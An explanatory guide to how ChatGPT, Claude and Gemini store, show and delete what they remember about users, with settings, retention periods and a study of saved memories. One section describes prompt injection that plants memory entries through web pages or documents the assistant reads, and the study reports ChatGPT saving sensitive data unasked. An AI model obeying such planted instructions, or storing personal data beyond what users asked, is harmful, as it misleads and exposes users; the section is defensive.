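# Viewing, controlling and deleting what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember

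## Where an assistant keeps what you tell it

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are AI assistants that run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to respond to what users write. A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the companies store information outside the model. They keep a history of past chats, and in recent years they have added a store of remembered facts and tools for searching old conversations. Users can see much of this and delete items from it. The companies also keep other copies on their servers for security, legal or research purposes, and use some chats to train later models.

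Suppose someone types "I am moving to Lisbon in May" into an assistant while asking about phone contracts. The sentence can reach seven places.

| Place | Who can see it there | Lookup by user | Removing one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | The user; an employer, for work accounts; sometimes company reviewers | Yes | Yes, by deleting the chat |
| Memory store | The user; an employer, through data exports | Yes | Yes, by deleting the entry |
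| Index for chat search | Nobody reads it directly; the user sees the passages it returns | Yes, within one account | Only through the chat it points to |
| Server logs and backups | Company staff | By the company, while the account link lasts | Not by the user; the company deletes on a schedule |
| De-identified copies | Reviewers, including outside contractors | No | No |
| Training set | Company staff | No lookup open to users | No; the user can only hold back future chats |
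| Model weights | Nobody, as readable text | No | No practical way |

### From the chat to the trained model

A saved chat is the text of a conversation, which the company stores under the user's account. Gemini shows this history in two places, a list of recent chats and a log called Gemini Apps Activity. Deleting a chat from the list also deletes it from the log, along with any documents the user made in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. On a work account, the employer can see chats too. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of November 2026, says that an organisation's data exports include even incognito chats, which never appear in the employee's own history.

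A memory store holds information about the user separately from the chats, for use in later conversations. In ChatGPT, the Lisbon sentence might become a saved memory, which is a single remembered item. Claude keeps short files that the user can open and edit, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026). Google's version is less concrete. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (June 2026) lists "chat summaries, and personalized insights" among the content that Gemini generates and Google collects.

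Chat search works on the old conversations themselves. Searching a long history quickly normally requires an index, a lookup structure that the software builds from the text, which is additional data derived from the user's conversations. Anthropic does not describe how it builds its index. It says that Enterprise customers who manage their own encryption keys cannot search past chats, because encryption covers the content that the search would need to read.

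Users have no access to logs or backups. A log records what a system did, and a backup is a spare copy for restoring service after a failure. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, according to its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (as of October 2026), which does not mention backups. Google keeps even temporary chats with the user's account for 72 hours, partly in case of a system failure, though they do not appear in the visible history. The retention period, or how long a copy is kept, varies by company and type of data.

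De-identifying a copy of a chat protects the user, but it also means the user can no longer control that copy. Human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats to help improve the service, and Google disconnects each chat from the user's account before sending it to outside contractors. If the user later deletes the Lisbon chat, any reviewed copy remains for up to three years because it is no longer linked to the account. The copy may still contain identifying details, such as a street name or an employer, and Google advises users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Google also creates anonymized data from chats to improve its services, and no Gemini setting controls that processing.

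A training set is the collection of text a company uses to train a model. For personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may add both chats and remembered information to it when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. The Lisbon sentence could therefore enter twice, once as the user typed it and once as the memory ChatGPT made from it. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business, education and healthcare workspaces. Google trains on Gemini chats when a setting called Keep Activity is on. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Any trace of the sentence is spread across many of these numbers, so there is no "Lisbon" entry to find and delete.

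### How a remembered fact reaches a new conversation

When an assistant brings up Lisbon three weeks after a user mentioned it, the software has put a stored fact about the user into the model's input, the text the model receives before it writes an answer. The model's weights have not changed.

In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) published the instructions that OpenAI placed before every conversation in the first version of ChatGPT's memory. They told the model that it could send anything worth keeping to a tool named "bio", and that this information would appear in its context, meaning its input, in future conversations. In the Lisbon case, the model sends the tool a line such as "User is moving to Lisbon in May" while answering about phone contracts, and the software stores the line under the account. When the user later opens a new chat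 and asks how to find a dentist, the software adds the line to the input along with the question, so the model can suggest dentists in Lisbon. If the user deletes the line before opening the new chat, the software doesn't add it.

Later systems select from stored material instead of pasting in a fixed list, and add what they select to the model's input as text. ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to a new one, which OpenAI compares to custom instructions, the standing directions a user can write. ChatGPT looks for this information only when it is likely to improve the answer. Claude's chat search uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages that match the request and adds them to the input. The user sees the search as a step in the chat. Google's *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025) describes a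 similar feature for Gemini, which uses information from relevant past chats to write a response.

This is why a remembered fact is much easier to remove than a trace of training. The fact is stored as a distinct piece of text, and once that text is gone, the software cannot supply it again. Removing it only affects later inputs, however, so a conversation that already contains the fact will still contain it. Google noted in March 2026 that if a user turns off personalization in the middle of a Gemini chat, the earlier parts of that chat can still serve as context.

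### Sources and derived records

When a user first mentions Lisbon in a chat, that chat is the source, and any memory or summary the software makes from it is a derived record. Cascading deletion means that deleting the source also deletes its derived records. Whether this happens depends on the product and sometimes on its version.

Deleting a ChatGPT chat has never erased the memories saved from it. OpenAI warned of this in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), its announcement of the first test, and repeats the warning on its October 2026 help page. Claude's older memory was a summary of the user's chats, and when the user deleted a conversation, the summary dropped that material within 24 hours. In the current version, the entries Claude made from a deleted conversation remain until someone deletes them separately. Someone who learned in 2025 that deleting a Claude chat was enough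 would probably be wrong today, although a small number of organisations still have the older system. As of August 2026, Google advises Gemini users to delete a past chat to stop personalization based on it.

If a user deletes only the derived record, the assistant can create it again from the source. If a ChatGPT user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new remembered information from chats still in the history.

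A fact can also have several sources. The person moving to Lisbon probably has a flight confirmation in Gmail, and ChatGPT's memory can draw on uploaded files and, depending on plan and region, connected apps such as Gmail. As of March 2026, Google's instructions for removing information Gemini got from a connected app are to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. Disconnecting the app alone leaves the fact in old chats, and if the user only deletes the chats, Gemini can retrieve it from the app again.

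### Four things people call deletion

People use the word "delete" for four different acts, and a good deal of confusion about assistant memory comes from mixing them up.

Hiding a record only removes it from view. A ChatGPT user who archives the Lisbon chat no longer sees it in the main list, but OpenAI includes archived chats among the places to clear when removing a remembered fact.

Some controls leave a record in storage but stop the assistant from using it for personalization, or reduce how often it does. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option, according to OpenAI, reduces future references but leaves the underlying chat, file or email in place. Claude's "Pause memory" keeps every existing entry but stops Claude from using them. OpenAI may still make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off.

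Erasing the source means deleting the chat, file or email itself. In ChatGPT, a saved memory can survive this, so the assistant may still recommend Portuguese phone companies after you have deleted the conversation about Lisbon.

Deleting what the software derived from a source does not delete the source. In ChatGPT, "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the remembered information shown in its memory summary but keeps all past chats.

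To remove the sentence from an account, a user has to delete every source that contains it and every record derived from it. Doing so covers only the first three rows of the table. The company deletes logs and backups on its own schedule, and any reviewed copy that isn't linked to the account remains.

### From fixed lists to continual updating

OpenAI began testing saved memories with a small share of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024. OpenAI's later account, *Dreaming* (June 2026), dates the launch to April 2024. By September 2024, the feature had reached free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users. It kept a list of notes that became outdated. ChatGPT wrote these notes during conversations, usually in response to a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip.

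On 10 April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past conversations, at first for paying subscribers. Free users received a lighter version from June. A background process that OpenAI calls dreaming now went through the chat history and created memories that users had not asked for. From then on, any old chat could affect a new answer.

Google took similar steps at nearly the same time. According to its *Release Notes*, paying subscribers could first ask Gemini to remember their interests and preferences on 19 November 2024, and Gemini gained the ability to look back at past chats on 12 February 2025. In August 2025 Gemini began to learn preferences from past chats automatically, with the setting on by default, as *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced. Personal Intelligence, which followed in January 2026, let subscribers in the United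 States connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and was off by default.

According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude's memory launched first on workplace plans, reaching Team on 11 September 2025 and Enterprise a week later. Individual subscribers got it from 23 October, and free users on 2 March 2026. This version rewrote a summary of the user's chats once a day.

During 2026 both ChatGPT and Claude moved to memory that changes continually. In June OpenAI introduced a new system built on dreaming, which revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. The Lisbon sentence would presumably become a record that the user lives there, in words that no chat contained. On 10 July Anthropic replaced Claude's daily summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates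 during conversations, so a deadline changed in one chat is available in the next.

Ways to inspect all this came later, at least at Google. On 10 November 2026, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that Gemini users were getting a page where they could see, edit and delete what the assistant remembers. Google officially offers it to adult subscribers in the United States, although Keverenge's outlet, *Android Authority*, found it working in web browsers on a free account elsewhere. ChatGPT users got a similar summary in June, but it is less precise than the 2024 list, and OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may leave out details ChatGPT can still use.

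## Finding out what has been remembered

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each have a settings page that shows users what the assistant has stored about them. The assistants can also mark replies that drew on stored information. Both are worth checking, because the settings page includes facts the assistant may never have used, and the marks can lead users to the chat or file where a fact first appeared.

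| Product | What to look at | Where to find it | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Memory summary or saved memories | Settings > Personalization > Memory | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Sources | Below a reply | October 2026 |
| Claude | Topics list | Settings > Your Claude > Manage (in the older layout, Settings > Memory) | November 2026 |
| Claude | Searches of old chats | In the conversation itself | November 2026 |
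| Gemini | Memory summary | Settings > Personal Intelligence > Memory summary | November 2026 |
| Gemini | Past chats and other activity | Gemini Apps Activity, in the Google Account | August 2026 |
| Gemini | Saved instructions | "Instructions for Gemini", or "Saved info" in some regions | June 2026 |

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT has two versions of memory, which show users what it has remembered in different ways. The newer version shows a memory summary, which the user can correct by highlighting a passage or typing a correction into a text field. The older version shows a list of saved memories, which users on some plans can search and sort. As of October 2026, OpenAI lets some accounts switch between the versions by choosing "Saved memories" or "Try improved memory" on the Memory page. Switching does not delete chats.

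The list covers only saved memories. A separate setting, "Reference chat history", lets ChatGPT use details from past conversations that were never added to the list. With that setting on, ChatGPT may have information about the Lisbon move even if the list has no entry about it.

Sources may appear under a reply when ChatGPT has used personal context. They can point to a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or an email from a connected account. If ChatGPT suggests a dentist in Lisbon, the user can open Sources and may find that the city came from an old chat about phone contracts or a flight confirmation in Gmail. Sources do not appear in conversations shared through a link, so the recipient can't see what shaped the replies.

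### Claude

Of the three assistants, Claude has the most concrete display of what it remembers. As of November 2026, Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers appears in a list called Topics. Users can select a topic to read, edit or delete its text. The phone menus are different. According to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* (2026), users go to Capabilities and then "Memory files".

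By default, the list should contain nothing about health, religion, politics or similar subjects, because Claude saves these only if the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics. With the setting on, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves such an item, so the user can review it immediately. Each Claude project, which groups related chats and files, also has its own memory.

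The Topics list doesn't cover chat search, which lets Claude on paid plans search old conversations even if they left no entry in memory. The feature is on by default once an account has it. Each search appears as a step in the conversation (a "tool call"), and the reply cites and links to the original chats. Users can also start a search by asking a question such as "What did we discuss about Lisbon?", although the search can miss a passage that uses different words.

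Some people who use Claude at work can see less of what it remembers. Employees whose organisation still has Claude's older memory see a generated summary instead of topics. If an employer turns memory off for the whole organisation, existing entries stay in storage, but employees can no longer view them in their settings.

### Gemini

Before the Memory summary arrived in November 2026, users could see what went into Gemini's "personalized insights" but had no reliable way to see the insights themselves.

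Gemini users can look in two places, their saved instructions and Gemini Apps Activity. They can type instructions into the settings or tell Gemini during a chat to remember something, such as that they don't own a car. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an undated help page with older menu names, explains how to open, edit or delete each instruction. Gemini Apps Activity holds the user's prompts, feedback, general location and information from websites visited with Gemini. As of August 2026, when someone uses Gemini in Chrome, Google also temporarily logs page content to the account without showing it there.

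Users could find out what Gemini had inferred from all this only by asking it. In June, Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (2026) described a button, then in development, that only sent Gemini the question "What do you know about me?" Asking is a poor way to check, because the answer is also a generated reply. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, found the method inconsistent and said it did not always show how much Gemini had stored.

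Gemini's new Memory summary sorts stored information into categories such as relationships, work and interests. HelenTech's *Gemini アプリに「メモリーの要約」が追加。記憶している情報を確認、編集、削除可能に*, an article in Japanese from 10 November 2026, reports finding one category with a name, date of birth and address, and others about desk equipment and cars. A menu on the summary page opens a history with the date of each addition or change. The summary also includes information from connected apps, so an item may have no matching chat.

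According to Keverenge, Google requires the account to use English and have both Keep Activity and Memory turned on. Keverenge and HelenTech could not find the page in the mobile app, but a day later Ellis gave directions for finding it there. HelenTech adds that accounts on Google Workspace, the company's service for organisations, don't have the page because they don't have Gemini's memory.

Google may also be planning an itemised view. Oberoi and AssembleDebug found an unfinished "Remembered items" page in Google's software in October (*Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*, 2026). It would list text and images that the user had explicitly asked Gemini to keep, but not anything Gemini inferred.

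Gemini's labels for remembered information are less dependable than Claude's citations. When Gemini uses a saved instruction, the label "Your saved info" usually appears among the sources at the bottom of the reply, but Google warns that the label can appear by mistake. Citron, a product director at Google, wrote in 2025 only that Gemini "may indicate" when it uses past chats. Users can ask a follow-up question such as "Did you use any info from past chats", as 9to5Google (2026) suggested in February, but Gemini generates that answer too, so it may be wrong.

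Users may learn more by comparing two replies. As of March 2026, Google offered an option called "Try without personalization", which writes the reply again without the user's past chats, instructions or connected apps. If the mention of Lisbon disappears from the second version, it probably came from stored information. One comparison doesn't prove this, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

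### What the views leave out

OpenAI says a detail may be missing from ChatGPT's memory summary because it is less relevant, is unsuitable for a summary, or comes from a source that ChatGPT does not display individually. The sources shown for a reply may also omit some of the factors that shaped it. Users can therefore rely on what these views show, but ChatGPT may still remember or use details that are missing from them.

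Ellis's test of Gemini suggests the same thing, though it involved only one fact. Ellis told Gemini in Afrikaans to remember that the household had two cats, and the fact appeared in the summary in English. After Ellis deleted it from the summary, Gemini could no longer give the number of cats. It could still report that Ellis had changed something about cats there, so some trace of the edit was still reaching the model.

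An itemised list is easier to audit than a generated summary because each entry contains one claim that can be checked by itself. If a saved memory reads "User is moving to Lisbon in May", the user can decide whether it is true, look for the chat it came from, delete it and check later whether it has returned. If the list is complete, a missing entry also shows that the fact isn't saved. In a summary, one sentence may combine two facts, or a single phrase may draw on several chats. The wording can also change between visits even if the stored information hasn't, which makes it difficult to tell a deletion from a rewrite.

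A list, though, fills up with repeated and outdated notes, and few people will read a hundred of them carefully. A summary can combine those notes, keep up with changes, and include material from files and connected apps that never became a saved item. It is probably better for seeing the general picture an assistant has formed, but a list is better for confirming that one medical detail is gone. Gemini's dated history of changes partly makes up for this weakness of summaries, as does the version history that some ChatGPT plans offer for saved memories.

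### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Company help pages explain how memory is supposed to work. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the memories ChatGPT had actually stored for 80 people. The participants were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to the researchers. About a third were in the United States, and most of the others were in Germany, Italy, France and Spain.

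The researchers worked from the participants' conversations rather than their memory pages. They searched for records of the "bio" tool, which writes ChatGPT's saved memories, and traced each record back to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 participants, or about 32 each. The records show what ChatGPT saved at the time, so some of the entries may no longer exist.

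The team searched for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found explicit requests for only 84 of the memories, or 4%. By this count, ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the search would miss requests phrased in other words, and 30 of the 65 participants wrote mainly in languages other than English. But even if it missed four out of every five requests, ChatGPT would still have saved about 80% of the memories without being asked.

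This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which as of June 2026 described saved memories as details users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. By October, OpenAI's main memory page also mentioned details ChatGPT saves as useful context. People who look only for things they remember asking ChatGPT to save will miss most of the list.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the researchers used to label the memories, found personal data in 28% of them and data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as health or religion, in 7%. More than half of participants (54%) had at least one memory in these categories, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. Seven per cent of the 2,050 memories is about 144, so even if all 84 explicit requests had concerned sensitive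 subjects, about 60 memories would still have gone against the policy. These figures are rough, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time.

The study also reports that 52% of memories contain psychological information, though most of it is not alarming. By far the largest category, present in 73% of those memories, is "desires", which includes ordinary preferences and goals. But some entries were much more personal. One recorded a fear of failure over major career decisions, and another said that the user felt lonely despite having friends and family.

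Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's earlier messages or memories. They describe this 84% as "directly grounded" in what users wrote, but shared words don't show that a memory is accurate. Common words will turn up in any long history, and the figure falls to 47% when the comparison covers only the message that triggered the memory.

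In a second, more useful test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge whether each memory followed from the user's conversations. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. At those rates, a person with 32 memories would have about three doubtful ones. One user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been choosing music for someone else. Some of the "unsupported" memories were probably correct, because ChatGPT had taken them from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to.

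The 2,050 memories came from conversations with 22,971 user messages, so only about one message in eleven led to a saved memory. The researchers adapted other language models to imitate ChatGPT's memory writing and had them produce a memory for every message in a test set. Sensitive information appeared in 32% to 35% of these memories, compared with 28% of the real ones. The increase is partly due to the method, because the researchers had already removed most messages that contained no personal data. Still, the many messages that ChatGPT didn't save are relevant to its newer memory, which draws on the chat history more broadly. The study covers only saved memories, and its percentages may not hold for the summary that many users now see.

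### What users expect to find

People can only inspect a memory store if they know it exists, and some don't. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews in which a substantial group believed that an assistant's memory lasts only for a single conversation. Some of them started new chats to "reset" an assistant that was stuck on a bad instruction, which doesn't help if the instruction has been saved as a memory.

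Other participants thought of memory as an extension of the model's training data, so they might wrongly assume there is nothing to look up or delete. Others saw memory as something that actively processes information, which is closer to how current products behave, and many admitted they did not understand it. Interviews like these can't show how common each belief is among users in general.

### Memories that came from someone else

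Checking saved memories can also reveal ones planted by an attacker. Security researchers have shown that this is possible through prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the assistant will read, such as a web page or a shared document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. If the instructions are to save something, the planted text can influence later, unrelated conversations.

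A strange entry may be a wrong guess by ChatGPT or an accurate fact from a file the user uploaded, rather than the result of an attack. The most suspicious entries are instructions to the assistant, such as to recommend a certain company or trust a certain website, when the user has never expressed such a preference. If Sources or a citation leads to a chat in which the assistant read an outside page or document, that material is the likely origin. Opening the same document again could restore the entry after the user deletes it.

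## Keeping a conversation out of memory

Stopping an assistant from remembering something is easier than finding and deleting it afterwards. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can turn memory off for the whole account, restrict it for one chat, or open a temporary chat (called an incognito chat in Claude).

These controls can block reading, writing or both. An assistant reads memory when it uses saved information about the user in a reply, and writes memory when it saves something from the current chat for later. A user who wants a fresh opinion on the move to Lisbon may only need to block reading. Someone asking about a friend's divorce may only need to block writing, if they don't mind the assistant knowing their own city but want it to save nothing about the friend.

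| Control | Uses old memories | Creates new ones | Chat stays in history | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Memory off | No | Not while off | Yes | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT: locked chat | Yes | Not from new messages while locked | Hidden from the main history | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT: temporary, "Unpersonalized" | No | No | Only if saved | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT: temporary, "Personalized" | Yes | No | Only if saved | November 2026 |
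| Claude: Pause memory | No | No | Yes | November 2026 |
| Claude: memory off for one chat | No | No | Yes | November 2026 |
| Claude: incognito chat | Anthropic's memory page does not specify | No | No | November 2026 |
| Gemini: Memory off | Not from past chats | No | Yes, if Keep Activity is on | October 2026 |
| Gemini: Personal Intelligence off for one chat | No | Yes | Yes | March 2026 |
| Gemini: temporary chat | No | No | No | October 2026 |

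The ChatGPT rows have an exception. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the limited use of context for safety mentioned earlier continues when Memory is off, and even in an unpersonalized temporary chat. No memory setting turns it off, and OpenAI's help pages on memory and temporary chats don't define the high-risk situations that trigger it.

### Turning memory off for the whole account

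ChatGPT still saves chats to the history while Memory is off, and it may create memories from them if the user turns Memory on again. For example, if someone turns Memory off in March, mentions Lisbon in April and turns Memory back on in June, ChatGPT may then create a memory from the April chat. To prevent this, the user has to delete that chat before turning Memory back on, or leave Memory off.

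Some accounts have two narrower switches, "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history". When a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but keeps the chats themselves and the saved memories. A user can therefore stop ChatGPT from drawing on past chats and still let it use saved memories. The reverse isn't possible, because turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off "Reference chat history".

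Claude handles the March-to-June case differently. Its memory switch offers two choices, "Pause memory" and "Reset memory". Pausing stops Claude from adding new entries and using old ones. Claude does not go back and add conversations from the pause, so the April chat would stay out of memory for good. If the user had allowed Claude to remember sensitive topics, that setting comes back on when the pause ends. Resetting permanently deletes every entry, including those in the separate project memories.

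Claude has a separate switch for chat search, called "Search and reference chats". If someone on a paid plan resets memory but leaves search on, the Topics list is emptied, but Claude can still find and quote old chats. Turning off both memory and search stops Claude from drawing on old chats in either way.

In Gemini, the Memory setting controls whether Gemini uses past chats to generate "personalised insights" about the user. A second setting, Keep Activity, controls whether Google saves chats to the account, and it also affects training. If Memory is off but Keep Activity is on, Google still saves new chats. Gemini's memory works from saved chats, so turning Memory back on would presumably let Gemini use those chats too, as in ChatGPT. Saved instructions are separate from both settings, and Google keeps them until the user deletes them.

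Turning off Keep Activity is more drastic. New chats no longer appear in the history, and as of July 2026 Gemini also loses access to Gmail, Google Maps, Google Photos, Spotify and several other services. Older chats remain unless the user picks "Turn off and delete activity", according to Google. When the user turns the setting back on, Gemini regains access to its previously connected apps, so anyone who wants Gmail to stay disconnected has to disconnect it separately.

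Google is changing this arrangement. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 17 November 2026) describes a "History" setting that will let people keep their chats without contributing them to training. It was due to reach users worldwide over the following weeks. McNeal wrote that History is off by default, whereas Google's July help page had Keep Activity on by default for adults. Either the default has changed or the report is mistaken, and an existing user's setting may differ from both, so it is safest to check. The update also extends how long Google keeps chats when History is off, from 72 hours to about two months.

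### Restricting one chat

Claude users can turn memory off for a single chat in the "+" menu beside the message box. They have to do this before sending the first message and can't change the setting afterward. On the web and in the desktop app, a crossed-out icon then appears next to the chat's title. Claude doesn't use memory or search old chats in that chat, and it doesn't save anything from it to memory. The same switch works inside projects, where it also blocks the project's own memory.

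However, the chat stays in the history, and chat search can still find it from other conversations. If the user asks in a later chat, "What did we discuss about Lisbon?", Claude may retrieve the passage. If memory is on in that later chat, Claude could presumably save the fact. An incognito chat avoids this because Claude can't search it.

Gemini's control for a single chat does much less. As of March 2026, subscribers with Personal Intelligence could turn it off for one chat from the Tools menu. Gemini then ignores past chats, saved instructions and connected apps in that chat, but Google still saves the conversation to Gemini Apps Activity, and Gemini can use it to personalize replies in other chats. Someone who turns the feature off before describing a medical test probably wants to keep the test out of later chats, but Gemini can still use it there. The feature is on again in every new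 chat.

ChatGPT's locked chats are also easy to misunderstand. A user can put a PIN on chosen conversations, which removes them from the ordinary history and from search. This mainly protects them from another person who picks up the phone. OpenAI still stores the chats and uses them for training as before, according to *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026). ChatGPT can still use regular memory in a locked chat. While the lock is on, it doesn't use new messages from that chat to personalize others, but it keeps whatever it had already remembered. If the user permanently unlocks the chat, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation for memory, including the part written under lock.

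Claude users can also confine a subject to a project. By default, what Claude remembers in a project can come up in chats outside it. Turning off "Use account memory" on the project's page keeps the project's memory separate from those chats.

### Temporary and incognito chats

A temporary chat in ChatGPT can now use existing memories. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from 1 September, described a new menu with two modes. "Unpersonalized", the default, ignores memories, custom instructions and plugins, while "Personalized" can use all of them. The user has to choose before sending the first message. ChatGPT doesn't create new memories in either mode.

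The same update let users save a temporary chat, but saving it removes most of its protection. The chat becomes a regular one, even if it began as unpersonalized. ChatGPT may then create memories from it and OpenAI may train on it if the account's settings allow. Uploaded files may go into the user's Library, which ChatGPT's memory can also draw on. Someone who wants to keep an answer from a temporary chat would do better to copy the text elsewhere.

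Temporary status also covers only what OpenAI does with the chat. Some GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, send data to outside services through features called actions. Those services follow their own privacy policies and may keep the data longer and use it for other purposes.

Gemini doesn't personalize its replies in temporary chats, and it saves nothing from them for later personalization. 9to5Google lists Gems (customized versions of Gemini) and most connected apps among the features that don't work there, so a user can't ask a temporary chat to find a flight booking in Gmail. Users also can't return to a temporary chat after leaving it.

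The user starts an incognito chat in Claude by clicking the ghost icon at the top of a new chat outside any project. Claude adds nothing from the conversation to memory or to the visible history. It is unclear from Anthropic's memory page whether Claude still reads existing memories in an incognito chat. A user who wants to be certain that it doesn't can pause memory for the account first.

OpenAI and Google may keep a copy of a temporary chat for a limited time, so none of this makes a conversation disappear immediately.

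### Health, religion and other sensitive subjects

Of the three, only Claude has a visible setting that keeps sensitive subjects out of memory. The setting is on by default and covers health, religion, politics, race, ethnicity and gender identity. Users can turn it off in the settings or from a notice that Claude shows the first time it declines to save something for this reason. Claude could then remember a gluten allergy, to use Anthropic's example, and take it into account when suggesting recipes.

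Once the setting is on, Claude saves sensitive details from new conversations but does not go back through old ones. If the user turns it off, Claude deletes the sensitive entries it has saved, whereas pausing memory does not delete anything.

Claude does not save some kinds of information to memory, even if the user asks. As of November 2026, Anthropic lists these as government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Claude tells the user when it refuses to save something. Someone moving to Lisbon could ask Claude to remember the city and, if the setting is on, a chronic illness, but not their residence status.

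The exclusion applies only to memory entries, so a conversation about an illness remains in the history, where chat search can find it. But once Claude has used accounts linked through its Personal Finance feature, it is designed to keep that entire chat out of both memory and search.

The exclusion also depends on the software detecting a sensitive subject. A note that the user "needs a flat near the kidney clinic" is about housing, but it also reveals something about the user's health. Anthropic says it evaluates memory for safety, but its help page gives no figure for how often such notes are saved anyway.

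ChatGPT and Gemini users have to do more themselves to keep sensitive information out of memory. OpenAI warns that such information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and Dash and colleagues found it in the memories of many of the accounts they studied. Google says that when Memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalize replies.

Both companies recommend temporary chats for such subjects, which is good advice for people who know in advance what they will discuss. But people often mention private matters in passing. A user might start an ordinary chat about Portuguese phone contracts and explain ten minutes later that they are moving for hospital treatment. The chat can't be made temporary at that point, so the user can only continue in a temporary chat and delete what is already there. Claude's default protects such users without requiring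 them to plan ahead.

### On or off by default

Claude's memory is on by default for free and paying individual users, as Gemini's use of past chats was at launch. Google's stated reason was "to help Gemini give you more relevant responses", and Anthropic likewise stresses that users have to repeat themselves less. This reasoning has some merit, since the many people who never open the settings would not benefit from a feature that is off by default.

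Critics accept that memory can be useful but object to how the assistants use it, or to users having to opt out. TechRadar's *Gemini is about to remember everything, unless you tell it not to* pointed out that anyone who doesn't want Gemini's memory has to turn it off, though it said this takes little effort. Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week* reported that replies became more focused and stopped including details from unrelated chats. The reviewer said memory saved time on things like writing tone and recurring tasks, but preferred to choose what the assistant knows by writing instructions. This is one person's impression, and it concerns answer quality more than privacy.

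A better argument against default-on memory is that some people don't know there is anything to turn off, as the interviews described earlier showed. ChatGPT also saves most memories without being explicitly asked, so leaving the setting on can't count as agreeing to each one.

Google names consent as its legal basis for Memory in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear action by the user, and a switch that is already on would not meet that standard, so Memory presumably has to be off by default there. But Google also claims a "legitimate interest" in using past conversations to give more relevant answers, and that basis doesn't require consent.

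The companies already use opt-in where they see more risk. Claude users must opt in to memory of sensitive topics, Gemini users must opt in to connecting Gmail or Photos, and OpenAI's newer memory is off by default in its healthcare product. But in ordinary workplaces, where employees used to have to turn Claude's memory on themselves, Anthropic now has it on by default in most organisations created since 31 October 2026.

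Opt-in can also come with pressure. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* describes leaving past-chat memory on but declining to connect other apps, despite what the title suggests were repeated prompts. Someone who eventually agrees just to end the prompts has not chosen much more freely than someone who never found the switch.

Using different defaults for different kinds of information, as Claude does, seems better than a single rule for everything. An assistant that wrongly remembers that someone likes short answers does little harm, but an unwanted note about an illness can come up in front of a colleague. It also matters how easily users can undo the effects of a default. ChatGPT can build memories from old chats when someone turns the feature on late, so most users would lose little if it started off. Someone who discovers late that it was on has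 to find and delete what it saved. Claude users would lose more if memory started off, because Claude saves entries only as they chat and does not go back for what it missed.

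## Deleting a remembered fact

If the move to Lisbon falls through, the user may want the assistant to stop bringing it up. The fact is probably stored in at least two places, the chat about phone contracts and a memory that the software made from it. The assistant can keep using the fact as long as it can read either one, so in the current versions of ChatGPT and Claude, the user has to delete both. Google tells Gemini users to delete the chat, which is simpler, but saved instructions and connected apps can still hold the fact.

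| Product | If the user deletes only the chat | If the user deletes only the memory | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories | The memory stays | The chat stays, and ChatGPT can use it if "Reference chat history" is on | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT, memory summary | The summary may still contain the fact | The chat stays, and ChatGPT can use it | October 2026 |
| Claude, topics | The entry stays | The chat stays, and on paid plans Claude can search it | November 2026 |
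| Claude, older summary | The summary drops the chat's material within 24 hours | The chat stays, and Claude can search it | November 2026 |
| Gemini, information from chats | Gemini stops using the chat to personalize replies | The chat stays, and Gemini can look it up | October 2026 |
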